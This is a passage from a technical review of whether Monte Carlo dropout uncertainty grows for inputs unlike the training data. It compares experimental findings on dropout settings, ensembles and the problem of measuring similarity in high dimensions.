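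Fort and colleagues provide only partial support for that stronger claim. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on images of house numbers. A measure of disagreement was 0.384 among separate training runs and between 0.034 and 0.155 for several ways of sampling around one run. They did not report this measure for dropout.

The most direct evidence also comes from Djupskås and colleagues' curve experiment. They combined the dropout predictions of networks trained from different random starts on 50 points with the smaller noise level. The combined uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the data, much like that of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network.

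A standard identity makes clear where the rise came from. If each network contributes the same number of passes, then

combined variance = average dropout variance + variance of the networks' mean predictions

Suppose the dropout variance is 0.01 everywhere, and the variance of the mean predictions is 0.001 near the data and 0.09 in the gap. The combined variance then rises about ninefold, from 0.011 near the data to 0.1 in the gap. The whole increase comes from the variance of the mean predictions, which a deep ensemble measures without any dropout. Djupskås and colleagues saw flat dropout variance from each start, so their combined result fits the same pattern. It supports the diagnosis and means that the success of combined models can't be credited to MC dropout.

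Djupskås and colleagues also combined networks trained without dropout, switching it on only for prediction. The resulting shape was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods, so training with dropout did not produce the correct shape and may have weakened it. Dropout training may restrict the solutions a network can reach, which would make separate networks more alike in the gap.

The heads in the bootstrap experiments shared all their hidden layers, so they were much closer to a single network than to a deep ensemble. In some versions of the 2020 experiment, every head also learned from all the data, so the heads differed mainly in the random starting weights of their output layers. These versions still separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than dropout did. In this task, varying the starting weights of the last layer was enough, without training ten complete networks.

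Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, also found that networks near one solution need not be alike. They built ensembles whose members all lay in one basin, a connected region of weights that fit the data well. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, a simple single-basin ensemble reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a deep ensemble. Training the members to imitate networks from other basins narrowed the gap, so finding diverse networks within one basin took information from outside it. The study measured performance on classification benchmarks, not the growth of variance away from the data, so it bears more on why the variance might not grow than on whether it does.

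An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of one, which removes the main practical attraction of MC dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the advantage of deep ensembles shrinks once their individual members are well calibrated. The two approaches can also be combined. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Fort and colleagues found that combining separate runs with sampling around each run gave complementary improvements in accuracy and in the quality of the predicted probabilities.

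## The view that the result depends on how dropout is set up

Gal and Ghahramani saw dropout variance grow past the end of the carbon dioxide record, while Djupskås and colleagues saw it stay flat on another simple curve. Both results may be right, because the networks were very different. Gal and Ghahramani used five hidden layers of 1,024 units, and Djupskås and colleagues used two layers of 32.

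A dropout setting can multiply the variance at every input by the same factor. This doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, and variance that is the same at every input stays that way. A setting can explain why some experiments show growth and others don't only if it raises the variance by a larger factor at some inputs than at others.

### Dropout rate and width

Verdoja and Kyrki began with a network that can be solved by hand because it only sums weights that dropout switches on and off. With 500 weights, their formula predicts that raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples the variance to 0.199, and they measured 0.214. The formula also implies that doubling the number of weights roughly halves the variance. But this network has no input, so it can't be used to test whether the variance differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

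They then trained a larger non-linear network with one input on 32,000 examples, again at rates of 0.2 and 0.5. When the data had a constant average and the network had no constant term in its last layer, the variance was the same everywhere and larger at the higher rate. On other functions, the variance rose and fell with the size of the output. The choice of units can therefore affect the variance. In the simple network, predicting a temperature of 293 kelvin instead of 20 degrees Celsius would multiply it by about 215. A constant term in the last layer could absorb the 273-degree offset, so the variance can also depend on whether the network has one.

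A user can also change the dropout rate after training. In a network with one hidden layer, the variance is proportional to p/(1 − p) when the weights stay fixed, so going from 5% to 30% multiplies the standard deviation by 2.9 at every input. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025) describes such a test on a network that reconstructs particle tracks. The researchers trained it at 10% and ran it at rates from 5% to 95%. Below 30%, the uncertainty kept the same order of magnitude for a given average score, so they concluded that the choice of rate does not matter. But a factor of 2.9 is also within one order of magnitude, and it would matter to anyone who needs calibrated intervals.

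Retraining at a new dropout rate changes the weights as well as the masks. In *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, Seoh (2019) fitted 20 noisy points on a cubic curve with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. At a rate of 0.5, the uncertainty band was wider than at 0.1 and the average prediction drifted away from the curve. At 0.9, the prediction was almost a horizontal line and the band had narrowed again. More dropout doesn't always increase the variance, because the masks have little effect on the output of a network that has learned very little.

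More recent work searches for a suitable dropout rate. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes the method's poor calibration relative to ensembles largely to its dependence on the rate. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), on a type of brain tumour, describes a systematic test of rates up to 0.6. It warns that a low rate may underestimate uncertainty and a very high one can harm the predictions.

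### Activation function and depth

The evidence that setup changes the shape of the variance is strongest for the activation function. In Gal's noisy-curve experiment, which kept the data and network size fixed, uncertainty grew far from the data only with ReLU units. On Seoh's cubic curve, the shape of the uncertainty also depended on the activation function, widening smoothly towards both ends with ReLU and forming a staircase with tanh. But his test inputs covered the same range as the training data, and a cubic function is largest in magnitude at the ends of that range, so output size could explain the widening.

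The effect of depth is harder to judge, because a shallow network may differ from a deeper one in its average prediction as well as in its variance. Gal reports in *Uncertainty Quality* that networks with four and five hidden layers gave the same results on the carbon dioxide record, but that shallower ones failed to fit it. Foong and colleagues found that adding layers did not help in gaps between training inputs.

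### Which layers carry dropout

Gal left dropout off the input layer because dropping a network's only input makes the sampled function zero everywhere. With hundreds of inputs, losing one matters much less, so this reason doesn't apply directly to images or weather records.

Verdoja and Kyrki found that the magnitude of the output affects the variance most visibly when dropout comes just before the last linear layer. Non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the effect. They suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

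Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, used an arrangement of this kind. Their network predicts the radiation dose from a proton beam, and its dropout layers come before a series of ordinary ReLU layers. They report that dropout variance grows under distribution shift, when test data come from a different source or different conditions than the training data. This fits the advice, but ReLU units can produce growth even when the advice isn't followed.

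In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg compared dropout placements directly. They trained some networks to name single traffic objects cut out of American driving images, and others to draw a box around them. The shifted test images included German streets, Canadian winter weather, simulated rain and fog, unusual examples of known classes (such as concrete mixers), and unknown objects such as traffic cones.

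They tried dropout throughout the network, throughout its final layers (the head), only before the output layer, and only between the feature extractor and the head. They ran the comparison under shift on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three networks. For naming objects, dropout just after the feature extractor generally worked best, but dropout before the output layer worked better on odd examples. For locating objects, dropout after the feature extractor made the uncertainty estimates worse under every shift, while dropout before the output layer improved their calibration.

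The location results give a cleaner comparison of placements because every version used a dropout rate of 0.05. For naming, the search chose 0.15 after the feature extractor and 0.05 elsewhere, so rate and placement changed together. Diet and colleagues also measured accuracy and calibration, not whether the variance rose. Their results show that placement affects how useful the estimates are under shift, but not that a particular placement makes variance grow as inputs become less familiar.

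### Weight decay and training

At a fixed dropout rate, shrinking a network's weights reduces its variance, but *Concrete Dropout* points out that the network then fits the data less well. Weight decay also shrinks the weights. It could change how the variance differs between inputs as well as its overall size, because fitting the data does little to counteract weight decay in units that the training examples rarely activate, and those units might have added variance on other inputs.

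Gal used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the solar irradiance record, and the variance rose in the gaps. Djupskås and colleagues used 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times as strong if both programs define the penalty in the same way. The difference is a plausible reason for their flat result, but nobody has repeated either experiment with the other's value.

Training length can also matter. On Seoh's cubic curve, a network trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) showed almost no uncertainty. After 400 epochs, its uncertainty still wasn't lower where there were training points, as it should have been. On a yacht dataset, log-likelihood on test data improved from −7.33 at 40 epochs to −2.32 at 400 and −1.27 at 4,000. Much of that gain came from better predictions, since the typical error fell from 9.2 to 0.7.

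In *Illustrative Discussion of MC-Dropout in General Dataset*, Alarab, Prakoonwit and Nacer (2021) trained a classifier for 50 epochs on 1,000 points from two classes in a plane. Mutual information was 1 at a test point near the border between the classes but 0 at a point far from both the border and the data. Short training probably doesn't explain this negative result, because the classifier was trained on 50,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 80,000 in Seoh's longest run on the cubic curve and 8,000 in his middle one. The classifier's probabilities may instead have saturated away from the border, as they do in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem.

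Finally, a user can train without dropout and switch it on only for prediction. This improved the shape of the uncertainty in Djupskås and colleagues' combined networks, but their test mixed disagreement between dropout masks with disagreement between networks, so it doesn't show how the change affects a single network.

### Learning the dropout rate

The usual way to choose a dropout rate is to train networks at several rates and keep the rate that does best on held-out data. If each of four layers can have any of five rates, there are 625 combinations to train. Gal, Hron and Kendall made the rate adjustable by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the weights.

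Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in p would change the loss. An ordinary mask entry is 0 or 1, so it jumps instead of changing gradually. Concrete dropout replaces it with a smooth approximation. For each unit, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

z = sigmoid((1/t) [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))])

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant, 0.1 in the published code. The network multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z. With p = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of almost 0, so the unit stays on. A draw of 0.95 gives 0.9994, so it is nearly off. Since z changes smoothly with p, training can adjust the rate.

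If training minimised only the prediction error, it would tend to lower the rate to make the masks agree. The Kullback–Leibler term from the variational derivation pushes the other way. For a layer with K droppable units, it contributes

−(K/N) [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

to the loss per example. The expression in square brackets is an entropy, which is highest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5. Dividing by N weakens the pull as data accumulate, and the rate falls.

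The network with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose every example has the output 1, the noise variance is 1, and there is no weight decay. The loss is then lowest at

p = 1/(1 + e^(N/2))

which is 0.38 for one example, 0.12 for four and 0.007 for ten. This answers Osband's objection that dropout variance doesn't shrink with more data. In fact, it shrinks too fast here. With ten examples, the dropout variance is about 0.007, while an exact posterior with a prior variance of 1 would have 0.09. In a wide network, losing one unit does less damage, so the rate should fall more slowly.

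The published experiments are consistent with that. Networks with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned a noisy straight line. As the number of training points grew from 10 to 10,000, their dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and their epistemic uncertainty fell too. On handwritten digits, larger networks kept higher rates in their later layers. The input layer's rate fell to essentially zero on all the standard regression datasets, which supports Gal's decision to leave dropout off the input, at least when there are plenty of data.

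Gal, Hron and Kendall measured the fall in uncertainty on the straight line using test points from the same distribution as the training data, where uncertainty ought to fall. But a learned dropout rate applies to a whole layer for every input, and the training loss includes no unfamiliar inputs that could keep the rate from falling. Caldeira and Nord's pendulum experiment shows how far the rates can fall.

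The pendulum network was much narrower than the straight-line network and was trained on nine times as much data as the largest straight-line dataset. Both differences favour lower dropout rates.

### Comparing the experiments

The table sets the main experiments side by side. Dashes mark settings omitted from the comparison.

| Experiment | Activation | Rate | Layers with dropout | Unfamiliar inputs | Dropout uncertainty there |
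| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy curve, *Uncertainty Quality* | ReLU | 0.5 | Hidden | Beyond the range | Rose |
| Same curve | Tanh or sigmoid | 0.5 | Hidden | Beyond the range | Did not rise |
| Solar irradiance, Gal and Ghahramani | ReLU | 0.1 or 0.2 | – | Gaps | Rose, but too little |
| Sine curve, Postels and colleagues | – | 0.1 | One, near the output | Beyond the range | Rose |
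| Curve with a gap, Djupskås and colleagues | ReLU | 0.15 | Hidden | Gap and beyond the range | Flat |
| Pendulum, Caldeira and Nord | ReLU | Learned, below 0.0001 | All | Beyond the range | Mostly zero |
| Turbulence formula, Grogan and colleagues | ReLU | 0.001 | Hidden | Region left out | Rose, but tiny |
| Mirrored room, Sedlmeier and colleagues | – | 0.05 or learned | – | Start and goal swapped | Often lower late in training |
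| Two classes in a plane, Alarab and colleagues | – | 0.4 | Hidden | Point far from data and border | Zero (mutual information) |
| Soil moisture, Fang and colleagues | LSTM | 0.6 in the national model | – | Other regions | Rose |
| Outdoor to indoor images, Kendall and Gal | ReLU | 0.2 | After each convolution | Another image collection | Rose on average |

The dropout rate alone can't explain the disagreement. Djupskås and colleagues found that the variance stayed flat at a dropout rate of 0.15, which is between the rates of 0.1 and 0.2 that Gal and Ghahramani used, and the variance in the turbulence experiment rose even at 0.001. A rate close to zero does explain the pendulum result. The activation function explains why tanh and ReLU networks behave differently, but not why the variance grew in one ReLU network and stayed flat in another.

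Width, depth, weight decay or training length may explain the difference in results. Gal and Ghahramani's networks differed from Djupskås and colleagues' in at least the first three, and the data differed too. Changing one setting at a time on the same curve would take little compute, but until someone does it, we can't tell which setting matters.

The kind of unfamiliar input also confounds the results, since most of the clear increases on simple curves came from extrapolating beyond the training data, not from gaps within it. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no input dropout, the variance is convex in the input at every dropout rate and width, so tuning those two settings cannot make it higher inside a gap than at both edges.

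### Tuning for surprises

On the view that everything depends on the settings, the variance no longer serves as a warning of unexpected inputs if a user must tune dropout on data that resemble them. Diet and colleagues recommend choosing the layers according to the expected type of shift. A car maker that expects rain can follow this advice, but it then has less reason to trust the estimates when the camera records something nobody anticipated.

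The view also risks being impossible to refute, because a defender can decide whether the dropout settings were good after seeing whether the variance rose or stayed flat. To make the view testable, its defenders have to specify the good settings before the experiment.

Its defenders can reply that tuning on ordinary held-out data has sometimes been enough. Diet and colleagues chose their dropout rates using validation images similar to the training data. Full MC dropout had a lower calibration error in locating objects than an ensemble of five networks on seven of the eight shifted test sets, all except heavy rain, but the ensemble was better calibrated in classifying objects on six of seven. Fang and colleagues also chose the dropout rate for their national soil moisture model using data from a later year at the same places, not from new regions.

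This reply is only partly convincing. Dropout's calibration error in locating objects still rose from 0.171 on familiar images to 0.256 on unknown objects and 0.296 in heavy rain. In the pendulum experiment, dropout tuned on ordinary data had the best calibration of the three methods inside the training range and the worst outside it.

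## The problem of measuring and picturing similarity in many dimensions

To test any dropout settings, an experimenter has to know how much each input differs from the training data. When each input is a single number, the difference can be read off the horizontal axis of a plot. Images, text and molecules have no agreed measure of similarity. "The patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while two paraphrases may share almost no words. Two molecules can differ by a single atom and behave quite differently in the body. Experimenters who choose different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same dropout outputs.

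### Raw distance

The simplest measure for images is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose an image shows the digit 1 as a vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with pixel values of 0 or 1. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, which gives a distance of √40, or about 6.3. Adding a horizontal bar of 6 pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, but gives a distance of only √6, or about 2.4. By this measure, the 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, call geometric distance a poor choice for images because it matches perceived similarity badly.

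Distances also become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. In 2 dimensions, the distance between two random vectors with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are several times as far apart as others. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the average is about 78 and the standard deviation is 1, so about 95% of pairs are between 76 and 80 apart. This happens because the squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. Its average grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root.

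*The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) describes a 1999 result that, under a broad range of conditions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost the same distance away. The exception is data whose distances fall into separate groups. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) concludes that nearest-neighbour search with three classical distance measures becomes meaningless as the number of dimensions rises.

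That conclusion is too strong here, because the standard deviation of the distances also stays small. If the 3,072 entries of a new vector have a standard deviation 10% larger than those of the training vectors, its average distance to them is about 82 instead of 78. This 5% difference is easy to detect because it equals four standard deviations of the distance. But if a single entry moves five standard deviations from its average, which would be extraordinary for that entry, the typical distance rises by only 0.16. Raw distance can therefore reveal a slight change spread over the whole input but miss a drastic change in one part of it.

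*The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives examples in which the relative differences in distance vanish but the nearest neighbour of a noisy point is still very probably the correct one. Real data also tend to be easier than random vectors. Nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in many dimensions, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning a few underlying quantities account for most of the variation.

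### Almost everything is extrapolation

The usual definition of extrapolation in many dimensions relies on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation otherwise. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie inside.

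A point inside the convex hull of the training data lies within the data's range in every direction. With 50,000 training points and a single random variable, a new value falls outside the training range about 0.004% of the time. With 3,072 independent variables, about 12% of new points fall outside the range of at least one. A point within all 3,072 ranges can still be outside the hull, because the hull also has a limit in each of infinitely many slanted directions.

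Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 0 if there are fewer. As a rough guide, the threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that the chance of a new input being a weighted average of training inputs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, but that doesn't raise the chance if the part they fill is curved. For example, one number is enough to give a position on a circle, but no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it.

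They also checked real images, using 512 features from a late layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images, using only random subsets of these features.

| Features kept | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

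An ordinary test photograph is therefore as much an extrapolation as an X-ray, even though the network may well classify it correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same source. On this definition, the claim that dropout variance is higher under extrapolation becomes empty, because there are almost no interpolated inputs to compare with. The convexity limit that Foong and colleagues proved for shallow networks also rarely applies, because it restricts the variance only at inputs inside the hull.

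The degree of extrapolation can still differ. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images lie outside the hull of the training set, but that the extent of extrapolation is "significant yet limited".

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the conclusion itself. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all test images were inside the hull in that compressed space, but about half were when he used 16 numbers. Whether a test image counts as interpolation therefore depends on how far the analyst compresses the data.

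His more useful finding is that the hull matters little. In the 16-number space, distance to the nearest training example generally predicted correct classification better than hull membership did. An image inside the hull but far from any training example was more likely to be misclassified, while an image just outside the hull was likely to be classified correctly. The results for one type of network on CIFAR-10 were less consistent across distance measures. All the images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the study didn't test how well such distances work for foreign inputs. Still, the results suggest measuring how far an input is from the training data rather than checking whether it is inside the hull.

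### Density models

A density model learns how probable different inputs are, so it seems to offer a way to identify unfamiliar inputs by their low density, without choosing a distance measure. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that Glow, a model that computes densities exactly, assigned higher densities to SVHN's photographs of house numbers than to images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on.

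The results are in bits per dimension, which are lower for images the model rates as more likely. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers, which the model had never seen. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely, at 1.833 against 2.958. Two other kinds of density model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as more likely.

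In many dimensions, a point with high density is not necessarily typical of the samples. For the random vectors above, density is highest at the vector of all zeros, which has length zero, yet nearly every sample has a length close to 55. The counterpart in images would be a plain grey square. For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference between the datasets by the averages and variances of the pixel values and the curvature of the model's density.

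Researchers have proposed many fixes, such as correcting for an image's complexity or testing whether its density is typical rather than high. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the paradox as an open problem. The paradox may mostly affect images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data. If so, density could be a better measure of similarity for weather records than for photographs.

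### Distances between features

Distances can also be measured in feature space, the network's own internal representation. A shifted 1 should have nearly the same features as the original, because the network has learned to give both the same label. One common choice is the distance to the nearest training example. Another is the Mahalanobis distance from the training average μ:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

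Here x is the list of features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

Suppose the rent network has two inputs, floor area and number of rooms, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A flat at (2, 2) is large and has many rooms, while one at (2, −2) is equally large but has very few. Both are 2.8 from the average in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, which reflects how much stranger the second flat is. For classifiers, researchers usually compute the distance to each class's average and keep the smallest.

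Distances between a network's features can be misleading because the network learns only what helps with its task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

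Even when the features contain the difference, the formula may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular foreign dataset from ImageNet. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for the network they examined in detail, the combinations that worked for one foreign dataset worsened detection of others, so choosing them correctly requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

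The layer matters too. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, fitted a density to its activations at several depths, and used low density as the sign of an unfamiliar image. These are the AUROCs for two foreign datasets, the house numbers and STL10, another collection of photographs of objects:

| Layer | House numbers | STL10 |
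| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.790 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.871 |
| 19 | 0.091 | 0.821 |
| 34 | 0.736 | 0.651 |

An AUROC of 0.042 means that, measured at the first layer, a random house-number image was closer to the training data than a random CIFAR-10 test image 96% of the time. By layer 34 the ranking was mostly right for the house numbers but had become worse for STL10. If dropout variance rose with distance measured at layer 34, the same variances could well fall with distance measured at layer 9.

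### Testing a network against itself

Measuring distance with features from the network under test can also hide dropout's failures. If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the variance depends on an input only through that layer's activations. Two inputs with the same activations therefore have the same variance and the same feature distance from the training data. If a network trained on cats but not dogs produces similar activations for both, the dogs will be close to the training data and could have low variance. A plot of variance against distance would then appear to show dropout working, even though neither measure had identified the dogs as unlike the training data.

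Some of the agreement between dropout variance and Mahalanobis distance can come from their similar formulas. With a single output and dropout on the last hidden layer, the variance is a weighted sum of the squared activations, as in the formula for one hidden layer, so it is a weighted squared distance of the activations from zero. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a weighted squared distance of the same activations from their training average. Very large activations increase both, even if the training set contains inputs that produce them.

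Postels and colleagues rotated handwritten digits in steps of 20 degrees and added increasing noise to images of house numbers. As the images changed, the uncertainty they derived from the density of deep layers behaved much like the uncertainty from MC dropout and deep ensembles. They present this as a merit, because density needs only one pass through the network. However, the similarity is also a reason to choose a different measure as an independent check on dropout.

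Using features from a different network would break the arithmetic link and remove blind spots that only one network has, but not those that both share. Two classifiers trained to sort the same photographs into the same classes probably share many blind spots.

### Physical variables and dataset labels

Known physical variables provide a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on a trained network. An experimenter can compare pendulums by length, and soil moisture data by rainfall, temperature and soil texture, with geography as a rough substitute. Someone still has to choose and weight the variables, and photographs can't be described by a short list of physical variables.

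Experimenters can create such a variable for images by altering them in measured steps, as Postels and colleagues did with their digits. But a larger alteration doesn't always make an image less familiar. For example, a 1 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 1 again, and a 6 looks like a 9.

The crudest substitute for measuring similarity is to label every image in another dataset as unfamiliar. This requires no distance measure, but it ignores how much some of those images resemble the training data. In one of Postels and colleagues' tests, the images labeled unfamiliar were CIFAR-10 test images flipped left to right. Every layer, and an ensemble of ten networks, scored almost exactly 0.5. A mirrored photograph of a horse is still an ordinary photograph of a horse, so these scores reflect a bad label rather than bad detectors.

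Postels and colleagues also object to equating out-of-distribution detection with epistemic uncertainty. In their view, an out-of-distribution input should have high epistemic uncertainty only if the network does worse on it. A method that flagged every house number would score perfectly at identifying which dataset each image came from, but it might still not indicate which familiar images the network will misclassify.

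### Flattening the data into a picture

Researchers often plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by projecting every point onto the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. The projection can shorten distances but never lengthens them, so points far apart in the plot are also far apart in the original space, while points that overlap in the plot may be separated in the directions PCA left out. This is a particular problem for unfamiliar inputs, which may differ from the training data in exactly the directions where the training data hardly vary.

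The t-SNE method converts the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges all the points in the plane so that the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Close neighbours tend to stay together, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them can be misleading. UMAP, a newer method, links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network. It has similar strengths and weaknesses.

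t-SNE and UMAP both adjust their distance scale to each point's surroundings. In t-SNE, an isolated point gets about as many effective neighbours as one in a dense region, and UMAP normally treats a point's nearest neighbour as fully connected to it, however far away it is. A warehouse in a dataset of flats could therefore appear at the edge of a cluster of large flats. This adjustment makes clusters easier to see, but it removes much of the information needed to judge whether dropout variance grows with distance.

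Balestriero and colleagues tested eight projection methods, including t-SNE but not PCA or UMAP, on the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions. No corner is a weighted average of the others, so each is an extrapolation from the rest. All the flat projections lost this information and made the data look much more like interpolation than it was.

*Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness in Machine Learning* (Flovik, 2024) describes a network trained to predict the pressure of an ideal gas and tested on simulated real gases. A t-SNE plot of the gases contained no clear clusters or outliers, yet the average error ranged from 0.48% on unseen ideal-gas data to 3.55% for xenon. Temperature, volume and amount of gas had the same distributions in every case, and only their relation to pressure changed, so the plot's failure to show a difference was only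 partly due to t-SNE. Nothing computed from the inputs alone, including dropout variance, could have revealed the problem.

### Dropout uncertainty on a map of digits

Smith and Gal plotted dropout uncertainty between the data points as well as at them. They trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit into two numbers, which serve as coordinates on a map. The decoder can turn any position on the map into an image, which the usual t-SNE plot doesn't allow. They decoded positions all over the map, ran the images through a dropout classifier and shaded each position by its mutual information.

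Close to the data, the map showed low mutual information, as it should, even on the borders between digits, where the images were ambiguous but still resembled digits. The entropy of the average prediction was high on those borders, so it would have wrongly flagged these images as unlike the training data.

Farther out, the map had what Smith and Gal call "holes", where the classifier was very confident although the decoded images were essentially nonsense, such as a meaningless shape it labelled a 2. In other large regions far from any training data, the average prediction was uncertain but mutual information was low, meaning that the different dropout masks gave similarly uncertain predictions. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points removed some of the overconfident regions.

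The holes are good evidence that dropout uncertainty doesn't rise reliably with distance from the training data, because anyone can see, without a distance formula, that the images in them are unlike digits. They are weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs, because Smith and Gal didn't report what share of the map the holes covered, and the map is a two-dimensional sheet within a space of 784 pixel values. Steps of the same length on the map can also change the image greatly in one place and hardly at all in another, so distance on the map doesn't measure how much two images differ.

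In another test, Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of a 3 and a 7 gives an image that resembles no digit. Averaging their positions in the autoencoder's compressed space and decoding the result gives something closer to a plausible, if ambiguous, digit. Along the example path they plotted, mutual information stayed roughly constant for the decoded blends but peaked in the middle for the pixel blends. The halfway images from 3,000 random pairs showed the same difference. This is among the better evidence in favour of dropout, because both kinds of blend lie between the same two digits and uncertainty was higher for the kind that looked unlike the training data.

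They also tested a prediction that Gal and Ghahramani had left open, that uncertainty should increase for adversarial images, which stay very close to normal photographs in pixel distance. In a cat-and-dog classifier with dropout only before the final layer and 20 passes, mutual information separated adversarial images from normal and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the attack. Doubling the permitted change to each pixel raised the AUROC for only one of three attacks, and only from 0.657 to 0.661. Uncertainty therefore increased somewhat, but unreliably and with little relation to the size of the change.

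### Dropout and Mahalanobis distance compared

Flovik's second experiment compared dropout spread directly with the Mahalanobis distance. A network with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.1 predicted the pressure of an ideal gas from temperature, volume and amount of gas. The relation between these inputs and pressure now stayed the same, but the test set had a higher average temperature than the training set (300 instead of 273 kelvin), a smaller volume (9 instead of 10 litres) and more gas (11 instead of 10 moles).

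The average error was 0.26% on familiar data and 0.60% on the shifted data. Beyond the Mahalanobis distance that contained 95% of the training data, both the errors and the spread over 100 dropout passes increased. Error was more clearly related to the distance than to the spread. Flovik concluded that the distance, which needs only one pass, may be a better guide to error than the spread, or at least a useful addition to it.

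He measured distance on the inputs rather than on the network's own features, which avoids circularity. But there were only three inputs, so this is barely a test of similarity in many dimensions, and he reports the results as plots without correlation coefficients. The shift was also mild. The centre of the test set is about 1.5 from the training average in Mahalanobis distance, while 95% of the training data lie within about 2.8, so many of the inputs labelled "out of distribution" were quite ordinary. The larger spread may also come from larger outputs, since the pressure at average conditions rose from about 22 to 30 atmospheres.

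*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images and tested how well different scores detected house numbers, photographs from 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and pure noise. The MC dropout network had one dropout layer before the output, with a rate of 0.5, and its score was the mutual information over 20 passes.

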